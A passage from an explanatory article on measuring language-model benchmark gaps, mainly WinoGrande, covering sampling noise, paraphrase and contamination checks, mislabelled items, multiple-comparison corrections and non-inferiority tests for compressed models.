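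Even if the gain is real, the 16 subjects cover a narrower range of knowledge than the full MMLU. This matters little to a developer choosing between datasets, but a great deal to someone who wants to report an MMLU score. WinoGrande has no subjects to select from, and choosing individual sentences by their results would have the same problems as tinyBenchmarks.

### More items and pooled benchmarks

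The most direct way to reduce item-sampling noise is to add items of the same kind. WinoGrande already has 9,248 training sentences that passed the same filter as the validation items and have public answers. Using both sets would give 10,515 items, reducing the paired standard error for Gemma and Llama from 1.06 points to about 0.37 and the minimum detectable gap from 3.0 points to 1.0. The risk is that developers may have trained one of the models on these sentences, since they were released for training.

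Rewording existing sentences would be safer in this respect but would add less information, because a model's results on two versions of an item are correlated. The tester would need a clustered standard error to account for this correlation.

A longer test doesn't reduce every kind of noise. When Heineman and colleagues drew random samples of different sizes from six benchmarks, all six improved up to about 1,000 items, but some gained little after that. The full AutoBencher set, with more than 30,000 questions, had more noise between checkpoints than 300 questions from ARC-Easy. Shifts that affect a whole type of question, like those in the Greek study, could explain this. Item-sampling noise, which their ratio doesn't include, would have kept shrinking as the samples grew.

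Testers can also pool several benchmarks, but simply averaging the scores can make matters worse. The standard error of a gap between two models is about 0.4 points on MMLU and 4 on HumanEval. The plain average of the two gaps has a standard error of 2 points, five times that of MMLU alone. Wang recommends combining the $z$ values instead, where $z_i$ is the gap on benchmark $i$ divided by its standard error:

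$$z_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}.$$

The weights $w_i$ can all be set to 1, which counts every benchmark equally, or to the square root of each benchmark's number of questions, which counts every question equally. For Gemma and Llama, $z$ is 1.27 on WinoGrande and 1.97 on HellaSwag. Both choices of weights give a pooled $z$ of about 2.3 and a p-value of 0.02, so the two benchmarks together give stronger evidence in favour of Gemma than either does alone.

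That calculation is only an illustration, and it leaves out two other benchmarks in Kotawala's data. A tester who pools only the benchmarks that favour a particular model will find significant results too often, so testers have to choose the benchmarks and weights before they see the results. Pooling also assumes that the benchmarks measure a common ability, or that the reader cares about the combined score. A pooled lead for Gemma doesn't show that it is better at WinoGrande sentences. In a comparison of training recipes, one lucky run can raise a model's scores on all the benchmarks, so pooling may leave much of the training-run noise.

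Pooling only very similar tests avoids mixing different abilities but reduces the noise less. Adding the 273 original Winograd sentences to WinoGrande's 1,267 would lower the standard error by about 9%.

The table matches each remedy to the noise it reduces.

| Remedy | Noise it reduces | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous score | Training-run and checkpoint noise on some tests; decoding noise if models answer with a letter | May improve without more right answers |
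| Average of late checkpoints | Checkpoint noise, and decoding noise in written answers | Needs saved checkpoints; differences between training runs remain |
| Average of repeated answers | Decoding noise | More computing; no use under the standard WinoGrande rule |
| Answer texts instead of letters | Training-run noise in small models | Lower scores for large models |
| Selected items | Some of the extra noise of a short test | Needs results from many other models; less reliable than the full test |
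| Selected subjects | Checkpoint noise, relative to the differences between models | Changes what the test measures |
| More items of the same kind | Item-sampling noise, and training-run noise that varies from item to item | New sentences are expensive; models may have seen existing ones |
| Pooled benchmarks | Item-sampling noise | Answers a broader question than any one benchmark |

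## Whether the questions measure commonsense reasoning

Reducing the noise makes a gap between two models more certain, but it doesn't show which ability produces the gap. In tests by Gevers and colleagues, Llama 2 70B got 78% of WinoGrande's validation sentences right and Llama 2 7B got 69%. By Wang's rule of thumb, nine points is about seven standard errors, so the larger model is clearly better at this test. It may have more common sense, or it may only be better at using word associations that give the answers away. This uncertainty concerns the benchmark's validity, which is how well it measures the ability it is meant to measure.

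### Rewording every sentence

Gevers and colleagues checked WinoGrande's validity by paraphrasing the sentences in its validation set. They reasoned that if a model works out what the blank refers to, it should do about as well on a paraphrase. Their collection, WinoWhat, moves the blank to the end of the text. In one example, pudding is at a store 15 minutes away and ready-made frosting is at one 5 minutes away. The original ends "The ____ was closer", and the paraphrase ends "so the closer choice was the ____".

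Five language models drafted the paraphrases. The researchers picked the best draft for each sentence and corrected 433 of them by hand. They rejected 82 of the 1,267 sentences as unsound, for example because of bad grammar or because word associations gave the answer away. They left another 22 out of the experiments because one annotator had doubts about them. The scoring also had to change because, with the blank at the end, there are usually no later words to score. The software instead compares the probabilities of the candidates themselves.

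| Model | Original sentences | Paraphrases | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% | 11 |
| Llama 2 13B | 72% | 62% | 10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% | 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% | 6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Llama 1 30B | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Pythia 1B | 54% | 53% | 1 |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 52% | 11 |

All 18 models did worse on the paraphrases, by 1 to 12 points. The drop for Llama 2 7B has a standard error of about 2 points even without pairing each question with its paraphrase, so chance can't explain it. Gevers and colleagues also sorted the sentences by the kind of knowledge they require (physical, social, numerical, spatial or temporal), and for every kind, at least one model did worse on the paraphrases.

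The models' ranking changed much less than their accuracy. Across the 18 models, scores on the original sentences and on the paraphrases have a correlation of 0.91. But models with similar scores can still change places. Llama 1 30B is two points ahead of Gemma 2 9B on the original sentences and four points behind it on the paraphrases. By Wang's rule, only the four-point gap is significant.

### Two explanations for the drop

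Gevers and colleagues conclude that models rely on features of the original wording, and that WinoGrande scores overestimate how well they reason. Moving the blank may instead have made the task harder for reasons unrelated to common sense.

The new scoring rule is the main reason to take the second explanation seriously, because scoring the candidates themselves favors common words and short ones. Trinh and Le found a similar weakness in whole-sentence scoring, though it may matter less in WinoWhat, where the model reads the deciding word before it reaches the candidate.

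Some of the paraphrases are also awkward or wrong. In an example that Gevers and colleagues gave the language models as a guide, Jill buys a new dress but wears an old hat, because she thinks the ____ will be less noticeable. The answer is the hat, but in the paraphrase the blank stands for the more noticeable item, so the answer becomes the dress. Three of the researchers rated 100 paraphrases for grammar and for the position of the blank, but not for whether the right answer had stayed the same. All three accepted 85 of them.

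Bad paraphrases probably don't explain the whole drop. If 15% of all the paraphrases had reversed the correct answer, a model with 69% accuracy on the originals would score about 63%, but Llama 2 7B scored 58%.

The results for Pythia fit both explanations. As the models grew from 1 to 12 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 54% to 63% on the original sentences but stayed at 52% or 53% on the paraphrases. The larger models may have learned cues that exist only in the original wording, or the new format may be too hard for weak models regardless of what they know.

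Gevers and colleagues plan to separate the effects of wording and scoring with another version that rewords the sentences without moving the blank, so the usual scoring rule still works. Without that comparison, the drop in accuracy is good evidence that the format matters, but weak evidence that models solve the original sentences without reasoning.

### Whether the models had seen the sentences

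A model could also do better on the original sentences because it saw them in training, which researchers call contamination. This is a reasonable suspicion because the validation sentences and their answers are public.

Gevers and colleagues searched for the validation sentences in the training data of two model families whose data are available. For each sentence, they found the longest run of words that also occurs in the training data, then had a language model check whether the whole sentence was there. They found none of the sentences in The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, and 22 (1.7%) in RedPajama, an open reconstruction of Llama 1's training data. Each of the 22 occurred once, in an academic paper.

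They then tested whether the Llama 1 models did better on those 22 sentences than on the rest. For the four model sizes, the p-values ranged from 0.054 to 0.267, so none of the differences was significant. The preprint lists p-values from two tests, one on the probabilities and one on right and wrong answers. The two columns are identical after rounding, so one was probably copied from the other.

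Accuracy on 22 sentences has a standard error of about 9 points, so the test would probably have missed any advantage of less than 20 points. The small number of sentences is better evidence than the p-values that memorisation explains little of the drop on the paraphrases. Memorising all 22 answers would have raised Llama 1 7B's score by only about half a point, but its score fell by 12 points on the paraphrases. Pythia 12B lost 11 points although its training data contained none of the sentences.

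Gevers and colleagues also reworded their 100 hand-labelled test sentences, whose official answers are not public, and 17 of the 18 models did worse on these paraphrases too. The drop was much larger on 100 sentences from the original Winograd Schema Challenge, where Llama 2 7B fell from 86% to 54%. More than half of that older collection is in RedPajama, so memorisation may well have raised the original scores.

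Given these results, memorisation is unlikely to explain the WinoWhat drop, but it could still matter for small gaps, because half a point is as large as many published leads on WinoGrande. The search could also miss reworded copies, and it doesn't cover newer models, whose developers may have used benchmark sentences for fine-tuning.

### Removing the question

Another way to check validity is to delete the question and see whether models can still pick the right answer. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025, revised 2026), Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues did this with Google's Gemma 3 12B on several commonsense tests. They also tried replacing the question with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text.

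| Benchmark | Guessing | With the question | Without the question | With filler text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% | 52.3% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% | 49.0% |

When the model was given only the answer choices, it kept nearly three quarters of its advantage over guessing on HellaSwag and PIQA, but none of it on WinoGrande.

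A model can often answer a HellaSwag question by choosing the best-written ending, because the right endings come from existing texts and an early language model wrote the wrong ones. One wrong ending recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions, and it found grammar or spelling mistakes in 24% of the right endings, and in at least one wrong ending for 69% of the questions.

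Contamination is probably not the main reason for HellaSwag's result. The models in the study chose the same answer about 68% of the time when the question was removed, and many of these answers were wrong. A model that had memorised the correct answers would be unlikely to repeat its mistakes.

WinoGrande's answers are usually single words or names that already appear in the sentence. Without the sentence, the names "Sarah" and "Maria" give no clue about who got the easier cases. The position of the right answer doesn't help either, since it comes first in 628 items and second in 639. The format therefore makes WinoGrande almost certain to pass this test. The result is also less impressive because the model scored only 58.9% with the question, so its accuracy could fall only about nine points before reaching chance. That low score probably comes from the scoring method, since Gemma 2 9B,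 an older and smaller model, scored 74% in Gevers and colleagues' tests.

Elazar and colleagues used a harder test that removed only part of each sentence. One version deleted both candidates, so a sentence about a trophy and a suitcase became "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other kept only the part with the pronoun or blank. On WinoGrande, their RoBERTa model fell from 71.5% on the full sentences to 53.1% in both versions, which is not significantly better than guessing with 568 items. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, the same model still scored 60.7% without the candidates and 64.9% with only the part containing the pronoun. WinoGrande therefore seems to have fewer of these shortcuts than the Winograd Schema Challenge, which it was meant to improve on.

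Chizhov and colleagues concede that HellaSwag may still be useful in engineering. The intended ending is the best one in most questions, so better language models tend to score higher, and the scores can help to rank models when combined with other tests. That may be enough for a developer checking whether a training run is going well. But Gemma-7B's borderline lead over Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag could reflect better recognition of well-formed text as easily as better commonsense reasoning.

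### Shortcuts that use the whole sentence

Deleting part of a question can't reveal a shortcut that depends on the whole question. Kocijan and colleagues give an example from the filtered WinoGrande collection in which a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the program must choose which of them has had terrible nerves recently. A program can match "nerves" with "anxiety" and pick the name closest to "anxiety". Deleting the names or the first sentence would break this shortcut, so the question would pass both of Elazar and colleagues' tests.

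Twin sentences give some protection against cues that don't depend on the changed word. Elazar and colleagues therefore recommend giving credit only when a model gets both twins right, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. But there are only 284 complete pairs, so the stricter score is noisier. Its standard error for their RoBERTa model is about 2.9 points, compared with 1.2 for ordinary accuracy. The rule also leaves out every item without a twin.

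The designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge assumed that a program would need common sense to understand its sentences, as people do. Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom helped create the challenge, now consider that assumption mistaken because a program may reach the same answers in another way. The sentences also cover little of what people know. For example, hardly any of the original ones involve reasoning about what someone else believes.

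The doubts about language models' common sense date from 2022 and may not apply to current models. The argument about the test doesn't depend on them, because a high score on this kind of sentence would not be enough to prove that a model has common sense.

### Wrong labels

Some items have the wrong answer marked as correct, so a model loses a point for answering them correctly and gains one for answering them incorrectly. This lowers high scores and narrows the gaps between models.

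Let $a$ be the model's accuracy against the truly correct answers, and suppose that a share $e$ of the labels is reversed. The model scores on a correctly labelled item when it is right, and on a reversed one when it is wrong. On a test with two options, its observed accuracy is therefore

$$(1-e)\,a + e\,(1-a) = e + a(1-2e).$$

If a fraction $e$ of the labels is reversed, a perfect model scores only $1-e$, and every accuracy gap between models is multiplied by $1-2e$. With 5% of the labels reversed, the highest meaningful score is 95%, a true accuracy of 80% appears as 77%, and a true gap of one point appears as 0.9 points.

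Reversing 5% of the labels shrinks the expected accuracy gap between two models by 10% but hardly changes its standard error. If the models disagree on an item, reversing its label only changes which of them gets the point, so the number of items that exactly one model gets right stays the same. Detecting the same true gap therefore takes $1/0.9^2$, or 1.23, times as many items. With 5% of its labels reversed, WinoGrande's 1,267 items give about the same power to detect a gap as 1,030 correctly labelled ones.

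The formula assumes that a model is as likely to find the truly correct answer on mislabelled items as on the others. This may be false, because a sentence that confused the people who labelled it may also confuse a model.

### Measured error rates

The best estimate is that 5.0% of WinoGrande's test questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) found 89 such questions when they translated all 1,767 test sentences by hand for *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*. They don't say how many had each problem, but the accuracy of four open models gives an indication.

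| Model | 1,617 sound sentences | 89 flawed sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.5% | 49.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.6% | 56.2% |
| Average | 81.3% | 56.5% |

If all 89 labels had been reversed and the independence assumption held, average accuracy on these sentences would have been about 19%. The models actually averaged 56.5%, much closer to the 50% expected from guessing, so most of the flawed sentences are probably ambiguous rather than mislabelled. The flaws seem to have caused the low accuracy, rather than unusually hard subject matter. After the translators corrected the sentences, the models averaged 73.0% on the Estonian versions, close to the 74.7% they got on the sound ones.

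An item that every model has a 50% chance of answering correctly distorts accuracy less than an item with a reversed label. If such items make up a share $q$ of the benchmark, observed accuracy is $q/2 + (1-q)a$. With $q$ at 5%, the two kinds of flaw compare as follows:

| | 5% reversed labels | 5% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a perfect model | 95% | 97.5% |
| True accuracy of 80% appears as | 77% | 78.5% |
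| True gap of 1 point appears as | 0.9 points | 0.95 points |

The gap between Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 3 27B is 11.1 points on the sound sentences and 10.7 points on the full test set. The full-set gap is about 4% smaller, close to what the coin-toss formula predicts.

The 5% figure depends on who is judging. Two other annotators reviewed the corrected Estonian sentences and marked the ones they couldn't decide. One marked 22 and the other 106, with only eight in common. Gevers and colleagues rejected 82 validation sentences, or 6.5%, but some of those have a clear answer and were rejected because they are too easy to guess from word associations.

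Chizhov and colleagues report a much higher figure for grammar mistakes. A small language model, Gemma 4 E4B, flagged mistakes in 39% of WinoGrande's sentences, compared with 35% of HellaSwag's questions and 20% of PIQA's. Gemma 3 12B did worse on the flagged sentences, so the mistakes seem to affect scores. But a sentence with a grammar mistake can still have an obvious answer, so 39% is not an estimate of the label-error rate.

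### Scores near the ceiling

Flawed sentences matter most when models get almost everything else right. In Ojastu and colleagues' tests on the English sentences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, scored 94.7%, with about 94 wrong answers. If the model had a 50% chance of getting each of the 89 flawed sentences right, they would account for about 45 of those mistakes, and its accuracy on the sound sentences would be about 97%.

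The flawed sentences also add noise to comparisons between strong models. By Wang's rule, two models with 95% accuracy should disagree on about 84 of the 1,767 test sentences. If both guessed independently on the flawed sentences, they would account for about 45 of the 84 disagreements. More than half of the evidence about which model is better would then come from sentences without a clear answer. The real share is probably smaller, because strong models are likely to interpret many ambiguous sentences the same way.

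Different reasoning settings can also cause gaps between the models in these tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.6% with minimal reasoning and GPT-5 scored 83.5% with none, while Claude ran with its default reasoning setting. GPT-5's 11-point deficit to Claude is far too large to be due to flawed items, but it is weak evidence of how the models would compare under equal conditions.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) shows that developers can miss real failures when they blame a model's remaining mistakes on bad labels. Developers tend to do this, and move on to a harder test, once scores on a benchmark reach 90% or 95%. The researchers had several leading models answer questions from 15 older benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected the wrong labels and removed the badly written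 questions.

A review of 200 sentences from the Winograd Schema Challenge removed five and found no wrong labels. Models current in January 2025 still made mistakes on the remaining 195. In one sentence, stirring coffee with a pen turns out to be a bad idea because "it" got full of ink. Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

The 2.5% error rate is lower than WinoGrande's 5%, as one might expect from sentences that experts wrote. But the two figures aren't fully comparable. Ojastu and colleagues examined every sentence, whereas Vendrow and colleagues' method misses any flawed question for which all the models give the official answer, so their count is a minimum.

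Two models near the ceiling disagree on few enough items that reading them all is practical. A tester can judge 84 sentences in an afternoon, preferably without knowing which model chose which answer, and then repeat McNemar's test without the flawed sentences.

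## Judging gaps in a published results table

Most readers have only a table with one average per model and benchmark. Without item-by-item results, they can't read through the disagreements between two models or run McNemar's test. They can still often tell when a gap is far too small to mean anything or large enough to believe.

### Five checks

1. Make sure that both scores come from the same evaluation setup. If the developers copied one of them from another paper, the prompt or the scoring rule may explain the whole gap, and no standard error allows for that.
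2. Find the number of items, $n$.
3. Estimate the share of items that exactly one of the two models got right, and work out whether the gap would be significant with that share.
4. Decide whether the claim is about two particular models or about the recipes behind them. A claim about recipes also has to allow for training-run noise.
5. Count the comparisons that the developers made, or could have made, before they picked this one.

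Papers often leave out the number of items. For WinoGrande it is usually 1,267, and readers can confirm this from a score with two or three decimals, because every score is a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of items. For example, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports a WinoGrande score of 74.901% for Llama 2 70B chat. That is 949 correct answers out of 1,267, and no whole number of correct answers out of the 1,767 test items gives the same percentage.

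For the third check, let $d$ be the share of discordant items and $\delta$ the gap. The paired standard error is close to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors only if

$$d < \frac{n\,\delta^2}{3.84}.$$

On WinoGrande, this limit is 0.8% for a gap of half a point, 3.3% for one point, 13% for two and 30% for three. A reader can then judge whether the two models could plausibly disagree on so few items.

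The accuracies themselves hardly restrict $d$. Two models that each score 75% may both be right on anything from 50% to 75% of the items, so $d$ could lie anywhere between 0% and 50%. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) uses the term "correctness agreement" for the share that both get right, and proves that equal accuracies don't guarantee agreement on single items. Results from similar pairs of models are a better guide. Dutta and colleagues measured how often a model's WinoGrande answers changed between right and wrong after quantization (storing the weights less precisely). Together with Kotawala's counts, their figures give these ranges:

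| Pair of models | Discordant WinoGrande items |
|---|---|
| A model and its 8-bit copy (GPTQ method) | 0.2% to 1.4% |
| A model and its 4-bit copies | 3% to 11% |
| Different 7B and 8B models | 14% to 19% |
| Two models at 78% with unrelated mistakes | 34% |

A one-point gap is therefore not significant between different 7B models, but probably is between a model and its 8-bit copy. For pairs that fit none of the rows, Wang's rule of thumb amounts to assuming that $d$ equals $p(1-p)$, which is 19% when the accuracy $p$ is 75%.

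### DeepSeek's base models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports WinoGrande scores for three of DeepSeek's base models, which have not yet had the training that turns models into assistants. V4 Pro scored 81.5%, V4 Flash 79.5% and the older V3.2 78.9%. DeepSeek tested all three with the same internal software and settings and no worked examples, so differences in setup don't explain the gaps. The report doesn't give the number of items, which is probably 1,267.

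Pro's lead over Flash is 2.0 points, or about 25 items. Its significance depends on how often the two models disagree:

| Discordant items | Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.63 | 3.2 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| 15.7% (Wang's rule) | 1.11 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| 31.4% (unrelated mistakes) | 1.57 | 1.3 | 0.20 |

The gap is significant if the models disagree on less than about 13% of the items. DeepSeek trained both on similar data, so their mistakes should overlap more than if they came from different companies. But Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash has 284 billion, so the actual disagreement rate could be above or below 13%. The WinoGrande scores are therefore some evidence that Pro is better, but they are not conclusive.

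The rest of the table is more convincing. Pro beats Flash on 22 of 24 benchmarks, and its 2.3-point lead on HellaSwag is almost seven standard errors by Wang's rule. Pro is probably better at WinoGrande sentences too, but most of the evidence for that comes from the other benchmarks.

According to the table's caption, scores within 0.3 points of each other count as the same level. That margin is too small for most of these benchmarks. On WinoGrande, it amounts to fewer than four items. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, each worth 0.6 points, so any difference exceeds the margin.

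Flash beats V3.2 on WinoGrande by DeepSeek's rule, with a lead of 0.6 points, or seven items. That lead would be statistically significant only if the two models disagreed on at most about 1% of the items, which is implausible for models of such different sizes and designs. On HellaSwag, V3.2 leads Flash by 0.7 points, which is about two standard errors by Wang's rule, and that rule tends to overstate the error on HellaSwag. The HellaSwag gap is much stronger evidence of a real difference, even though the two gaps are nearly the same size, because HellaSwag has eight times as many items.

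DeepSeek's claim that Pro is its strongest base model is about particular sets of weights, so training-run noise doesn't matter. But DeepSeek also attributes Flash's results to better architecture, data and training methods. Noise matters for that claim because it is about a training recipe, and the comparison includes only one run of each recipe. If retraining changes a WinoGrande score by 0.5 to 0.7 points, as seems likely for 7B models, the seed alone could easily produce a gap of 0.6 points.

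### Three models at chance level

Small models often score so close to 50% on WinoGrande that comparing them is uninformative. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists three versions of a 300-million-parameter model on its page *Commonsense Reasoning on Winogrande first 1000 examples (standard)*. It has similar pages for *Commonsense Reasoning on HellaSwag (first 1000 examples)* and *Word Prediction on LAMBADA first 1000 examples (standard)*. In LAMBADA, a model has to predict the last word of a passage. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the text, so lower is better.

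| Version | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (k=0) | 48.8% | 35.7% | 20.3% | 65.8 |
| k=64, DR only | 48.8% | 38.0% | 20.3% | 67.8 |
| k=64 + sink | 48.9% | 36.5% | 20.3% | 64.7 |

Random guessing on 1,000 WinoGrande items would score between 46.9% and 53.1% about 95% of the time. All three versions fall inside that range and slightly below 50%, so there is no sign that any of them can do the task. The highest-scoring version is ahead by one item, or 0.1 points. If all three are guessing, the gap between any two has a standard error of 2.2 points. A longer test would reduce that error, but their true accuracies would still be equal.

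The HellaSwag column looks more promising because guessing there gives 25% and the "DR only" version beats the baseline by 2.3 points. The gap is 1.5 standard errors by Wang's rule. It would be significant if the two versions disagreed on fewer than 14% of the items, which is possible because models tend to disagree less on HellaSwag than the rule predicts. But 2.3 points is the largest of three gaps on that test, and the same version has the worst perplexity on LAMBADA. If the developers trained each version separately, the training seed adds further noise. The lead is a good reason to run the remaining 9,042 HellaSwag items, but it doesn't yet show that the "DR only" version is better.

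The LAMBADA accuracies are identical, but each has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the tie doesn't show that the versions are equally accurate.

*First Passage Attention* (2026) handles the same situation better. Four small models scored close to chance on most of the standard tests, which included WinoGrande, and most of the differences had confidence intervals that contained zero. The paper treats these results as only descriptive and offers other evidence for its new attention method, including a test in which a model has to find a passkey hidden in a long text. At a length of 4,096 tokens, the new method found every passkey and a rival called FoX found 58%. With 50 items, a score of 58% has a standard error of 7 points, so even on such a short test, a gap of 42 points is too large to be explained by noise.

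### Picking the best of many

Suppose a team tests ten equally accurate variants of a model on WinoGrande and reports the best, and that the gap between any two has a standard error of 1.06 points, as for Gemma and Llama. Each variant contributes half the variance of a gap, so its score has a standard deviation of $1.06/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.75 points, around the common average. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant will therefore beat the average by about 1.2 points on average, even though it is no better than the others. The advantage is 0.9 points with five variants and 1.4 with 20.

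Significance tests don't prevent this if the team applies them one pair at a time. Ten variants form 45 pairs, and there is a 63% chance that at least one pair differs significantly at the 5% level. If the team instead compares the ten variants with a separate baseline, at least one will beat it significantly about 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single variant.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of comparisons, $m$. The probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so testing each pair at $0.05/m$ keeps the overall probability at or below 5%. For 45 pairs, the threshold is 0.0011, so a gap has to exceed 3.26 standard errors. In this example that is 3.5 points, compared with 2.1 without the correction.

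Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never stricter. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next smallest with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position $k$, that is no larger than $0.05\,k/m$. That result and all those before it count as significant.

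If five comparisons have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.038 and 0.30, a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level leaves only the first significant, because the threshold is 0.01. Holm's method also keeps the second, since 0.012 is below 0.0125. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the first four, since the fourth is below 0.04. A developer looking for promising variants to retest can control the false-discovery rate and tolerate a few false leads. Someone who announces that a particular model is the best needs Bonferroni or Holm.

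Kotawala applied the Bonferroni correction to all 40 comparisons in the leaderboard data. This raises the significance threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3.23, so a test needs 2.11 times as many items to detect a given gap with 80% power. The number of unresolved pairs rises from 11 to 14. Two of the three additional pairs have gaps between two and five points, and the third has a gap above five. The minimum detectable gap for Gemma and Llama on WinoGrande would rise from 3.0 points to 4.3. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction changed less and left every gap above five points significant.

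Public leaderboards keep adding results, so someone can announce a winner at the moment when a gap happens to look significant. Kotawala used a threshold that stays valid however often people check the results, and found that five of nine neighbouring pairs in an MMLU-Pro ranking were unresolved, compared with four under an ordinary test.

All these corrections depend on an accurate count of the comparisons made. DeepSeek's table has 24 benchmarks and three models, which makes 72 gaps between pairs of models. If the models were equally good at everything, about four of those gaps would still be significant by chance. Readers can count these gaps, but not the variants that a team tried and left out. As with prompt formats, a team can avoid the problem by choosing its best variant on items outside the validation set.

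### Averages over several benchmarks

Many papers rank methods by their average over a set of commonsense tests. If the tests have separate items, their errors are independent and the variances add up. The average of the gaps on $K$ tests therefore has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 + \dots + \text{SE}_K^2}.$$

The table shows this calculation for six tests, with both models scoring near 75% on each. The error in each gap comes from Wang's rule. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts.

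| Benchmark | Items | Standard error of the gap (points) | Share of the variance | Share without COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 4.33 | 82% | – |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 1.22 | 6% | 35% |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 1.01 | 4% | 24% |
| SIQA | 1,954 | 0.98 | 4% | 23% |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 0.76 | 2% | 14% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.43 | 1% | 4% |

The average has a standard error of 0.80 points, so two models have to differ by at least 1.6 points for the gap to be significant. COPA has only half a percent of the items but contributes more than four fifths of the variance. Without COPA, the standard error falls to 0.41 points and WinoGrande becomes the largest source of noise.

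Real tables often contain much smaller gaps. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) compares methods for converting a language model to a cheaper design that mixes two kinds of attention layer. In one pair of rows, the method FlashMorph2 averages 63.46% over eight tests and FlashMorph averages 63.26%. The gaps on the separate tests are:

| Benchmark | FlashMorph2's lead (points) |
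|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1.50 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.20 |
| SIQA | 0.51 |
| HellaSwag | 0.00 |
| LAMBADA | −0.12 |
| ARC-Easy | −0.12 |
| PIQA | −0.17 |
| BoolQ | −1.26 |
| Average | 0.19 |

FlashMorph2 leads by 19 items on WinoGrande. Because the overall score averages eight tests, this adds 0.19 points to it, which accounts for FlashMorph2's entire overall lead. On the other seven tests, the two methods differ by no more than a hundredth of a point. In another pair of rows for the same two methods, FlashMorph leads by 14 items on WinoGrande, and the averages are 62.90% and 62.89%.

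Wang's rule gives a standard error of 0.36 points for the average gap. Since both models come from the same original, they may disagree less often than the rule assumes. If 5% of the items on every test were discordant, the standard error would be 0.17 points, and the lead would still be only a little more than one standard error. The lead would be significant only if the models disagreed on less than 1.7% of the items. The claim is also about methods, so training-run noise adds further uncertainty. These two pairs of rows don't show that one method is better than the other.

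### Claims that compression costs nothing

Developers also use results tables to show that two models are equally good. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a new base model as "fully on par" with a predecessor that uses many more parameters per token. Developers of compressed models make similar claims when they call a loss of a few tenths of a point negligible.

If the only evidence that compression preserves accuracy is that the loss is not significant, the claim gets easier to make as the test gets less sensitive. Suppose compression lowers accuracy by three points, and the original and compressed models disagree on 5% of the items. A test with 100 items would miss this loss about three times out of four. The developer could then truthfully report no significant loss, despite having learned almost nothing about whether compression reduced accuracy.

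A non-inferiority test is a one-sided equivalence test. The margin is the largest acceptable loss, and the developer has to show that the true loss is smaller. Nobody minds if the compressed model turns out better, so only one end of the interval matters. At the 5% level, the compressed model passes if

$$\text{measured loss} + 1.645 \times \text{SE} < \text{margin}.$$

On WinoGrande, a 5% discordance rate is about 63 items. Suppose only the original model is right on 35 of them and only the compressed copy is right on the other 28. The measured loss is seven items, or 0.55 points, with a paired standard error of 0.63 points. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.38, so the loss is not significant. The upper limit for the true loss is $0.55 + 1.645 \times 0.63$, or about 1.6 points, so the copy passes if the margin for acceptable loss is two points but fails if it is one.

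A margin of one point is too strict for 1,267 items even if compression does no harm at all. With equal scores on the test, the upper limit would be 1.03 points, so the copy would have to come out slightly ahead to pass. If the true loss is zero, that happens 48% of the time. The number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing is

$$n \approx \frac{6.18\,d}{\text{margin}^2},$$

which is about 3,100 for a margin of one point and 770 for two. For Singh's median pair, with 9.2% discordant items and a margin of two points, it gives about 1,420. Singh's figure of 1,416 items, which is too low for an equivalence test, is therefore right for non-inferiority.

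The margin is a judgement about how large a loss a user would accept. A model with 75% accuracy on WinoGrande is only 25 points above guessing, so a loss of two points, though it may sound small, is 8% of the model's advantage over guessing.

### Answers that flip while accuracy holds

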